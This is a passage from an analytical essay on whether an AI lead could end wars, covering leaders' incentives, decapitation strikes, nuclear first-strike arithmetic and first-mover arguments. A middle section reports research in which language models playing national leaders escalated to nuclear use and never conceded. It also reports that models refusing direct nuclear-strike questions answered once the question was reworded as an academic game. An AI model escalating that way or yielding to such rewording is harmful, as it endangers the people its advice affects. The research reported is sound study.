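Maven sped up targeting, which American forces already did well. The bombing stopped in July because there were too few useful targets near the strait, too few interceptors and no agreed idea of what winning meant. Faster targeting could not fix any of these problems. AI that found small drones and mobile launchers before they fired, or that made interception cheap, might have reopened the strait and taken away most of Iran's leverage. Between 29 November and 3 December, American forces did destroy two drones that were trying to lay mines in the strait.

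The war is weak evidence against first-mover victory arguments, because they concern AI far more powerful than anything the United States used against Iran, such as systems that could invent new weapons, run whole industries or disable a rival's defences at once. It is better evidence against a more modest claim by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who promised in January that an "AI-first" strategy would bring a new era of American dominance.

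A long war also gives the weaker side time to catch up. Iran began supplying Russia with drone designs in about 2022, and Russia has since added AI to improve the drones' guidance and targeting. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel as Shanahan, said there were credible early reports that Russia was now sending the improved drones back to Iran.

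## Who on each side can decide to stop?

In a real war, a few people on each side decide whether to stop, and a peace that suits their country may put them in prison. When the other side has superior AI, they can become convinced that they are losing and still have no reason to settle. The bargaining model leaves this out because it treats each state as one player with one set of interests.

### The argument inside each government

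*Every War Must End*, which the strategist Fred Iklé published in 1971 during the Vietnam War, describes a struggle within each government between those who want to settle and those who want to fight on. Officials who would accept poor terms risk being accused of treason, while their opponents look like patriots even if they lead the country to ruin. English has no word as harsh as "treason" for destroying one's own country by fighting too long. Those who want to settle therefore have to organise quietly and wait, while those who want to fight on only have to block a decision.

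In two of Iklé's examples, the leaders' records protected them from the charge of treason. In June 1944 Finland's president, Risto Ryti, promised Germany in writing that he would not make a separate peace with the Soviet Union. Ryti resigned in August. His successor, Marshal Mannerheim, the country's most respected soldier, told the Germans that Ryti's personal promise didn't bind him, and Finland signed an armistice in September. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in 1958 with the backing of people who wanted to keep Algeria French, but gave it up over the next four years. Some of them called him a traitor, and a group of generals attempted a coup in 1961, but it collapsed within days.

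A leader can fight on in a lost war while thinking clearly, but some leaders do lose their sense of reality. The Kirkus review of Iklé's book said this happens when leaders must choose between abject surrender and destruction, and gave Hitler's last days as the example.

### Leaders with nothing to lose

In *Fighting for Survival* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans distinguishes three fates for leaders after a defeat: staying in power, losing only power, and being exiled, imprisoned or killed as well as losing power. The fate a leader should expect depends on how badly the war goes and on the type of government.

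These figures are assumed for illustration. The leader values staying in power at 100, leaving office unharmed at 40, and exile, prison or death at 0. Fighting on has a 10% chance of averting defeat and otherwise ends in a disaster after which any leader would face exile, prison or death.

| Government | Likely fate after a moderate defeat | Settling now is worth | Fighting on is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
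| Democracy | Loses office, unharmed | 40 | 10 |
| Dictatorship | Stays in power | 100 | 10 |
| Mixed regime | Loses office, then exile, prison or death | 0 | 10 |

In a mixed regime, several groups compete for power, but much of the population has no access to it. After a defeat, such a government is too weak to suppress all its opponents, and they have no regular way to replace it. Its leader loses everything even in a moderate defeat, so any chance of avoiding defeat is worth the risk of a disastrous one. Goemans calls this a gamble for resurrection. He found that wars in which the losing side was a mixed regime lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

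A demonstration of strength would do little to persuade this leader to settle. If the enemy's AI cuts the chance of rescue from 10% to 1%, fighting on is still worth 1 to the leader, while settling is worth 0. An offer of safe exile worth 20 would end the war if the leader believed it.

In *War and Punishment*, the book-length version of the argument, Goemans applies it to the First World War, with Germany as the mixed regime. In January 1917 Germany's leaders chose unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring in the United States, which declared war in April. The decision looks like a gamble by people who feared what would happen to them at home after a compromise peace. But it may also have been an ordinary mistake, because the German navy had calculated that submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months.

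Later research focused more on whether the leader was responsible for the war. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, counts leaders as culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Voters and other domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose, and tend to spare losing leaders who aren't culpable. Culpable leaders also achieved better results in their wars. This may be because they keep fighting until they win something, but leaders who choose to go to war probably also pick wars they expect to win.

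Leaders responsible for a civil war seem to gamble by fighting on. Prorok studied government and rebel leaders in a sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, and found that those responsible for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions. Their wars also ended more often in total defeat or major victory.

A safe exit has also become harder to offer to leaders responsible for atrocities, because a winner that promises not to prosecute them can't guarantee that courts elsewhere won't. Before 1998, when Augusto Pinochet was arrested in London, such leaders went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since then they have done so about seven times less often, and civil wars have lasted longer while they held power.

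### When new people take over

If a leader won't settle, someone else on the same side may. Stanley and Sawyer (2009) argue in *The Equifinality of War Termination* that wars often continue after both sides have learned enough to stop, and that ending them often takes a change in the governing coalition, the group whose agreement a government needs for major decisions. In *Ending the Korean War*, Stanley (2009) describes why the old coalition may keep fighting: its members may benefit from the war, they may receive bad information or misread good information, or they may want to stop but be prevented by rivals at home or by an ally.

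The two sides in the Korean War spent its last fifteen months deadlocked over prisoners. The Communist side wanted all of its prisoners back, and President Truman had publicly insisted that none should return against their will. According to Stanley, Stalin benefited from the war and kept a dependent China in it, while Truman could neither back down nor escalate. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, Stalin died in March, and the armistice followed in July.

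Slantchev, reviewing Stanley's book *Paths to Peace*, accepts that the Korean War did not cause Stalin's death, but most wartime changes of government are connected to the war. A new coalition often takes over because enough people have already decided that the old policy is failing, and then the real cause of peace is whatever changed their minds. Slantchev also doubts that Stalin could have kept China in the war, since a threat to withhold military aid means little to a government that wants to stop fighting. He tentatively suggests a simpler explanation, in which China made an offer because Eisenhower could credibly threaten to attack China itself, and Stalin's death persuaded the Americans that the offer was sincere.

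New leaders don't always bring peace. Churchill took office in May 1940 and kept Britain in the war. Richard Nixon had no responsibility for starting the Vietnam War and took office in 1969, after much of the public had turned against it, yet American forces fought there for four more years. Killing a leader can also leave the same coalition in power, as when Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father in March 2026. By Croco's definition, he inherited his father's responsibility for the war.

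If Slantchev is right, an AI lead could still help end a war through such changes in leadership. Repeated defeats that no general can explain away would discredit the people who promised victory. How soon that affects the war depends on whether anyone can remove them.

### Casualties and patience at home

On the stronger side, pressure to stop usually comes from the public, in large part because soldiers are dying. John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold.

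If Mueller's pattern still held, machines that prevented nine in ten casualties would leave support for a war about 15 points higher than it would otherwise have been, while preventing half would add only four or five points. His figures come from wars fought partly by young draftees, so they are a loose guide to a war fought by volunteers and drones. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans' tolerance of deaths in Iraq depended most on whether they expected the war to succeed. A state with better AI might therefore gain support from both fewer losses and more visible victories.

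Public opinion doesn't end a war by itself. *How Wars End* (Reiter, 2010) recounts that in the summer of 1864, Northern support for the American Civil War was collapsing, and Abraham Lincoln seemed certain to lose the November election unless he made peace and gave up the Emancipation Proclamation. He refused because the Proclamation had brought black soldiers into the Union army and he feared the consequences of retreating from it. Union troops took Atlanta in September, and Lincoln won the election. A few more months without a victory might have put his opponent, George McClellan, in charge of the war.

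If machines kept soldiers from being killed, people who want to stop a war would lose their best argument, though not their only one. The 2026 war on Iran, for example, also affected American voters through the price of oil. A state that could avoid both casualties and economic damage might continue a war for years because nobody at home would have a strong reason to end it.

### Killing the people who could surrender

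AI that sorts through intercepted calls and drone footage can also help find an enemy's leaders. Killing a leader who keeps fighting in the hope of surviving would remove the obstacle to ending the war, if the successor is willing to settle and can make the army obey.

Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004, reasoning that luck often decides whether the target dies. Successful attempts tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened large wars. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) made the same comparison for 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, and found that success made the insurgency more likely to end and the government more likely to win. But Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009), which covered nearly 300 cases, mostly involving terrorist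 groups, found that large, old and religious organisations usually survived the loss of a leader.

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Jordan measured whether the group collapsed, but a war can end without that. None of the three studies closely matches a war in which one state kills the other's leaders. Most assassins of national leaders were not acting for a foreign army, and insurgent groups rarely have a constitution that names the next commander.

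Russia's wars in Chechnya show how much depends on who succeeds a leader who is killed. A Russian missile killed the Chechen president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, in April 1996, reportedly by homing in on his satellite phone. That August his chief of staff, Aslan Maskhadov, signed an agreement that ended the war, largely because Chechen fighters had just retaken the capital. Maskhadov was the relatively moderate leader in the next war. Russian forces killed him in March 2005, weeks after he had declared a ceasefire and called for talks, and the leadership later passed to Islamists who wanted a state across the whole North Caucasus.

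The winner also needs someone on the losing side who can order the surrender. In a preface to a later edition of *Every War Must End*, Iklé faulted the United States for setting out to punish Iraq's leaders in 2003 and not seeking a formal surrender from them. In Japan in 1945, the emperor broke the tie in the war council, and it is hard to see who else could have. An air force able to kill him reliably in July might have lengthened the war by doing so.

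Hunting enemy leaders can delay a ceasefire even when the leaders escape. Leaders who know that software is monitoring calls for their voices send couriers instead of phoning, so an order to cease fire travels slowly and units may doubt that it is genuine. If surrender also leads to death or prison, the comparison that Goemans describes still favours fighting, even though being hunted makes fighting on more dangerous for the leader.

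### Language models as opposing leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put AI systems in the leaders' place. He had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the heads of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

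1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.
4. The game revealed both actions at once, and sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

The models chose among 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Every game included nuclear threats, and in 95% of games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Threats rarely worked. The opponent reduced its violence a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action, and only 18% of the time after actual nuclear use.

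Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, some of them only symbolic, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of moves.

GPT-5.2 became much more dangerous when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back. When it knew that the game would end on a fixed turn and that the side ahead would win, it used nuclear weapons in all eight games and won six. Schelling thought that a threat meant to force an opponent to act needs a deadline. But a player that expects to lose at the deadline may treat it as its last chance to attack.

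Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Their behavior may have a simpler explanation in the rules of the game. The side that escalated further gained territory at the other's expense. The scoring never rewarded both players for stopping, so the only deal that could benefit both was to avoid mutual destruction. The instructions also discouraged concessions. According to the instructions, backing down in one scenario would drive allies away, and defeat in another meant prison or execution for the leader. Goemans expects people in that last position to gamble too.

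In reply to a related criticism, Payne argues that the instructions can't have dictated the results, because the models behaved very differently under identical instructions. This is a good defence of his findings about escalation, where the models did differ, but not of his findings about concessions, which every model refused to make. Human players in the same game might have refused as well.

The game also left out everything else in this section. One model made every decision for its state, with no cabinet, election or successor.

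### From players to advisers

Governments are far more likely to ask a model for advice than to put it in charge. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026), a reply to the alarm over Payne's study, argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to let a machine decide or to follow its advice when they disagree with it. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. Singer worries more about leaders who misjudge a rival's AI, or who have only minutes to respond to a fast weapon.

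*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers, with each recommending a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers favoured threatening or using nuclear weapons. Payne's result looks much more escalatory partly because his games involved repeated decisions, about 31 per game on average. If each decision had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or worse, 93% of games would contain at least one.

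The mildest option in those scenarios was to refrain from escalating, so the test can't show whether a model would ever advise accepting a loss. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) is about starting wars, but it suggests what a model might weigh. Chupilkin asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, 64,000 times whether it would order an invasion, on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23, while heavy military deaths lowered it by at most about 10. An adviser with those priorities would see little reason to stop a war that was popular and going well.

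A model's advice also depends on how an official words the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues found that three of their eight models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included a few extra sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Even with identical wording, all five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. In a divided cabinet, a minister who wants to fight on and one who wants to settle could each keep asking until the model gave the answer they wanted.

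## Could an AI lead make the rival's consent unnecessary?

A state that could completely disarm its rival wouldn't need to care who in the rival's government wanted to stop fighting. According to the first-mover victory argument, sufficiently powerful AI would give its first owner that ability, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

The argument grew out of the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom meant an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", a phrase Mateusz quotes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis.

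Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea to argue that the United States should race to build such AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The survey *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes stronger claims from the same work: that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

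Later versions of the argument differ in how decisive the AI lead would be. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals in many disputes even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the deterrents would fail too. Only a strategic monopoly would make a nuclear rival's consent unnecessary. The game-theory paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes such a monopoly, which leaves the second state to reach AGI with almost nothing.

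The argument has five steps:

1. AI speeds up its own improvement.
2. This turns a small lead into a large one.
3. The leader converts the large lead into weapons or cyberattacks that can disarm a rival.
4. These also defeat nuclear retaliation.
5. The leader can hold on to what it has won.

AI already speeds up its own improvement. By late 2026 it wrote most of the leading labs' code and did a growing share of their research. How far this can go is less clear, because researchers also need computing power and time to run experiments. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could in principle give a state a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could gain one soon enough to matter. The objections below mostly concern the second claim.

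### How long a lead lasts

Nothing in the race so far suggests that the winner's monopoly would last for "near infinity", the estimate in an article from Australia's Lowy Institute. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the American lead over China in 2026 at about seven months, within the range of six to nine months that Chhabra of Anthropic gave.

Self-improvement could make a seven-month lead matter more. Suppose that AI research runs ten times as fast once models pass some threshold, and that the leader passes it seven months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made as much progress as it would once have made in 70 months. Aschenbrenner had something like this in mind, where a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. The gap in ability has then grown tenfold, but the rival now speeds up too, and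 if it follows the same path, it still reaches each new capability only seven months after the leader.

The leader could lengthen that period by cutting off the rival's supply of chips, guarding its own research better or sabotaging the rival's project. Pimpale suspects that the labs stay close in capability largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and that these leaks could stop if governments treated the secrets as a matter of national security. A long race might favour China, however, because it has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centres.

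Many of Bostrom's contemporaries imagined AI as an explicitly written program that could rewrite itself without lengthy training, so they had reason to expect that it could go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, leaving rivals behind. Because today's models need long training runs, Pimpale expects the same climb to take months or years, with several projects making it at once. *Against racing to AGI* points out that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems but not over one whose systems are only slightly behind.

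### From better models to weapons

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build the means of disarming a nuclear rival. A seven-month lead is less than a third of even two years, and the 18-month lead that Chhabra thought possible if Chinese developers couldn't train on American models' outputs would also be too short. This comparison slightly understates the leader's advantage, because a rival that catches up in models still needs time to build defences. But for most of the programme, the leader would be working against a rival with nearly the same AI.

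Some of the delay is physical. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a job brings smaller and smaller gains as the other parts take up more of the remaining time. Suppose a weapons programme needs seven years of design and software work and three years of building and testing. AI that does the design and software work ten times as fast cuts the total from ten years to 3.7, and AI that does it instantly still leaves three. AI could also shorten the building and testing, with better simulations and more automated factories, but building those factories would take time too.

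Pimpale's schedule may be too slow on the software side. In it, AI completes multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class missile submarines first went on patrol. A country that had learned how to detect submarines would still need to put the detectors in the ocean.

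Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence would bring quick victories, even if the leading side already had the weapons. Germany famously outwitted France in 1940, but its plan was a gamble. If the French and British generals had understood it sooner, they could have cut off the German columns in the Ardennes. AGI might find the best available plan, but it would still be a gamble. Opponents would also look for blind spots in a newly deployed system, which could fail in surprising ways, as present models do. For these reasons, and because of the problems of dispersed defenders, counter-measures and resupply described earlier, Weisiger expects AGI to give a real advantage over another advanced army but not to make that army collapse.

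This critique is stronger against the idea of a sudden conquest soon after a breakthrough than against a leading country that waits. If AI multiplied that country's industrial output over several years, resupply would become one of its main strengths instead of a limit.

Cyberattack is the quickest way to turn a model into a weapon, since it needs few factories. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), Senate testimony based on a RAND paper by Mitre and Joel Predd, gives the example of a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to launch a cyberattack in return. Such a strike would not by itself stop the victim's missiles. Mitre and Predd take the possibility of wonder weapons like this seriously, but they add that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.

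Some critical systems are protected by an air gap, meaning they are physically disconnected from outside networks. Weisiger thinks no AI could reliably get past one, though attackers have done so at least once. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, probably on portable drives, and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. But the attack took years to prepare and only delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

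### Six warheads out of 600

Katzke and Futerman note that a decisive military advantage would require eliminating every nuclear-armed rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

A rival with 600 warheads would have roughly as many as China did in 2025. If AI gave the leader a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, six would survive on average. The chance that none would survive is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the leader would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one, or roughly one failure in 5,700. A force with a 99% success rate would outperform any in history, but it would almost certainly leave the rival able to destroy some cities.

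Independence is a strong assumption, and changing it changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| Each warhead destroyed independently with probability 0.99 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Warheads sit in 60 groups of ten, and each group is destroyed with probability 0.99 | 6 | 55% |
| One tracking system guides the whole attack: 95% of the time it works and each warhead is destroyed with probability 0.9999; otherwise a fifth survive | About 6 | 89% |
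| Independent as in the first row, but missile defence stops 90% of survivors | 0.6 | 55% |

Warheads that share a submarine or a truck survive or are destroyed together, so a rival that concentrates its forces gives the attacker fewer targets to find. An attacker that relies on a single tracking system concentrates its own risk, because one failure can undermine the whole strike. The average number of surviving warheads is still about six, but the strike now usually destroys every warhead, and one time in twenty it leaves about 120.

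The leader would also have to take the 95% on trust. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nobody could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation that has thousands of uncertain steps, has never happened before, and can't be rehearsed against the real target. AI could run better simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions about what the rival is hiding. Officials as overconfident as those in the NATO survey might believe the figure anyway.

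How high do the odds need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a formula for the nuclear case. Let p be the chance that the strike works, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike itself. Attacking pays only if what the attacker would gain from success is worth more than

(I + (1 − p) × D) / p

If I is small enough to ignore, a 90% chance of success justifies a strike for a gain worth one-ninth of the damage. With a 0.2% chance, the gain would have to be worth more than 400 times the damage. Few disputes between states matter even a ninth as much as losing several cities. A government that believed its survival was at stake might disagree, so the fear of falling permanently behind is dangerous even when a disarming strike is unlikely to work.

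Missile defence could change these odds more than better targeting would. Pimpale notes that the United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. They are almost useless against hundreds of warheads. But suppose only six warheads survive a first strike. The defender can fire seven interceptors at each, and if their failures are independent, it has about a 98% chance of stopping all six. If each warhead comes with five convincing decoys, the defender has just over one interceptor for each of the 36 objects, and the chance falls to about 5%. The outcome then depends on whether the defender can tell warheads from decoys, which AI may help with, and on whether interceptors become cheaper than decoys.

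Even an imperfect strike might be useful to the side with the AI lead. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described two views on this. Most academic specialists think an attacker gains little of value by destroying 90% of a large arsenal, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", long the policy of the American government, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more believable threats.

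If the second school is right, AI could strengthen the leader's bargaining position even if the leader were far from capable of a perfect strike, but the rival would still have something to bargain with. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A confrontation between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A rival with six usable warheads can still bid, and if its government is fighting to survive, it may bid higher than an AI leader that only wants a good outcome.

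### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The numbers above depend on finding the weapons first. Silos don't move, so the hard part is the missiles on submarines and trucks.

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. But submarines are very quiet and have tens of millions of square miles to hide in. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Winter-Levy thinks this would improve the odds of finding any one submarine without ever making the ocean transparent. The drones can't operate for long, and many sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for retaliation for at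 least the next 20 years.

Missile trucks look easier to find. The leader already has more satellite images than its analysts can study, and parades provide plenty of pictures for training AI to recognize the trucks. AI could also narrow the area where a truck might be, so the leader would need fewer warheads to cover it. The trucks' owner can respond with netting, tunnels and dummy trucks, or by driving faster. None of this requires good AI, so a country years behind in AI can still protect its launchers.

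Pimpale gives the fullest reply to these doubts, focusing on a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrison and most of their missile submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles from the attacker's own submarines near the rival's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. Cyberattacks and strikes on the leadership could delay them further. Interceptors would shoot down any surviving missiles that the rival launched.

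Today no state could afford enough interceptors. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A superpower could then buy thousands of ground-based interceptors and, on Pimpale's longer estimate, around 100,000 more in orbit. This scenario is more serious than most versions of the argument because it relies on known technologies instead of unspecified inventions. Pimpale presents it as a technical possibility and doesn't try to show that a government would choose it.

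A weakness of the plan is that the rival must stay relaxed during a huge building programme. The rival can use satellites to watch rockets carry 100,000 objects into orbit. It would probably respond by sending out its trucks and submarines, which would make the strike much harder. Pimpale suggests disguising an orbital weapon as a data centre in space, but a spy could expose the disguise without the attacker knowing.

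Improvements in analysis would be harder to notice than new satellites. Winter-Levy warns that if AI suddenly extracted much more from the images and signals the United States already collects, other countries might not know that anything had changed. This could create a short period of real vulnerability.

The peacetime scenario also has limited relevance to ending a war. Once two nuclear powers are fighting, their forces will be on alert, with missile trucks dispersed and more submarines at sea. If a disarming strike works only when nobody expects it, a state already at war can't use one to end the war.

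### Retaliation without orders or missiles

Instead of destroying its rival's nuclear weapons, the side with the AI lead might try to cut them off from the people who give the orders. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, and some are certain to have flaws that AI could find. But an attacker couldn't safely test its software on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could use simulations, but they would be only as accurate as its knowledge of the network's design, which is heavily protected.

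Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to help ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Cutting communications therefore delays retaliation, which helps the attacker only if it can destroy the weapons before they are launched.

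A rival that expected to lose its missiles could also turn to other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. Fearon suggests smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers do with drugs, and hiding them there. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel very long distances. If submarines could be tracked throughout the oceans, states could put missile submarines in large inland waters, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. AI might also help the leader catch smugglers, but the leader would have to catch every one of them.

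These replies depend on having time to carry them out, and a sudden enough advance in AI might not leave any. Fearon also concedes that no defence would be safe if AI could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful. I think his argument does rule out assuming that a rival's retaliation can be prevented once AI is good at pattern recognition. A rival would probably keep the ability to retaliate through a gradual advance, but might lose it temporarily in a sudden one.

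Preparing for either would be dangerous. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to use AI more recklessly the less they trust their second-strike forces, raising the risk that a crisis escalates at machine speed. A state might also let junior commanders launch on their own authority so that killing its leaders wouldn't prevent retaliation, but this would make an accidental war more likely.

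The belief that an AI lead would be decisive can affect decisions whether or not it is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever a rival's AI can do, by making its own AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new weapons. If this worked, reaching AGI second would be bad but bearable, and both sides would have less reason to gamble.

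### What happens to a disarmed rival

If all of this is wrong and the strike works, the rival has no nuclear weapons left and the leader has lost nothing. Discussions of the argument tend to stop here. Mateusz observes that most advocates of racing don't say what the winner should do next.

The rival still has a population, an army, and engineers who know how to build warheads and train models. To keep its position, the leader must stop the rival from rebuilding. It has roughly three ways to do so.

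The country with superior AI could occupy its rival. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum. By that standard, occupying China would take about 28 million troops, more than twenty times the number of Americans on active duty. Robots and automated surveillance might replace many of those troops. Nobody has tried to govern a large, hostile population this way, so it can't be ruled out, but technologically advanced armies have often struggled against insurgents.

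Hendrycks and colleagues compare the owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison supports the first-mover argument less than it appears to, because the Spanish needed a great deal of local cooperation despite their large technological advantage. They took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of local allies and after a smallpox epidemic, and then governed for decades with the help of indigenous nobles.

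Alternatively, the leader could stay out of the rival's territory and bomb every new missile factory and data centre it detected. This is the strongest argument that a decisive lead could replace a settlement, because it doesn't require the rival's consent. It might work for a long time if the leader had good surveillance and cheap weapons, but the war would not end. The rival would have every reason to hide its work, and the strategy would last only as long as the leader could find the hidden sites and was willing to keep killing people to destroy them.

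The remaining choice is to make demands. Pimpale points out that a leading state with an obvious ability to disarm its rival might never have to use it, because the rival could give in without a fight. This would be far better than a nuclear strike, but it is still compellence, so it needs the rival's agreement and has all the same difficulties, including convincing the rival that it will be safe if it disarms. These difficulties would be worse after a surprise attack. A strike designed to kill the rival's leaders before they could retaliate might leave nobody able to order a surrender, and survivors would have little reason to trust a government that had just attacked them in peacetime.

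The leader's willingness to use its advantage matters at every stage. Bostrom separated the question of whether a leader has a decisive advantage from whether it would use it. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner could plausibly bring itself to use it, and defines success as stopping every rival from developing stronger technology. A democracy might lack a decisive advantage under that definition even if a more ruthless state with the same weapons would have one. American restraint toward the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, is some evidence that such limits are real, although the small size of its arsenal may also explain the restraint.

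Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent supporter of an American lead, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to a later essay by Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination. But Amodei's plan pairs the military threat with an offer, and other governments would still have to decide whether to accept it.

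## Could an economic lead settle a rivalry without war?

A state with superior AI might not need to disarm its rival if its own economy grew so large that resistance became pointless. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that one country or bloc could eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) contains a milder form of the idea. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and describes American policy as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

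### How one country could outgrow the rest

When two countries grow at the same constant rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Forethought expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the essay's formula, a country that starts with output Y₀ produces, after t years,

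Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. The growth rate is then always k times current output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. Say that one country starts at 25, another starts at 17, and k is 0.002. The first grows at 5% a year to begin with and the second at 3.4%. After ten years the first is about twice as large (50 against 26), and after nineteen it is ten times as large (500 against 48). In year 20 the formula gives the first country infinite output, so it must stop applying before then.

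Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. If one country had 25% of world output and all the others formed a bloc, the bloc would start with 75%, grow three times as fast and pull further ahead. Forethought therefore concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half.

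An AI lead could also give a single country more than half of world output. Suppose AI lets a state with 25% of world output grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of the others' combined output and grows about 26% a year relative to theirs. It passes half of world output once that ratio has tripled, which takes about 4.7 years. Reaching 90% takes a 27-fold increase in the ratio, or about 14 years.

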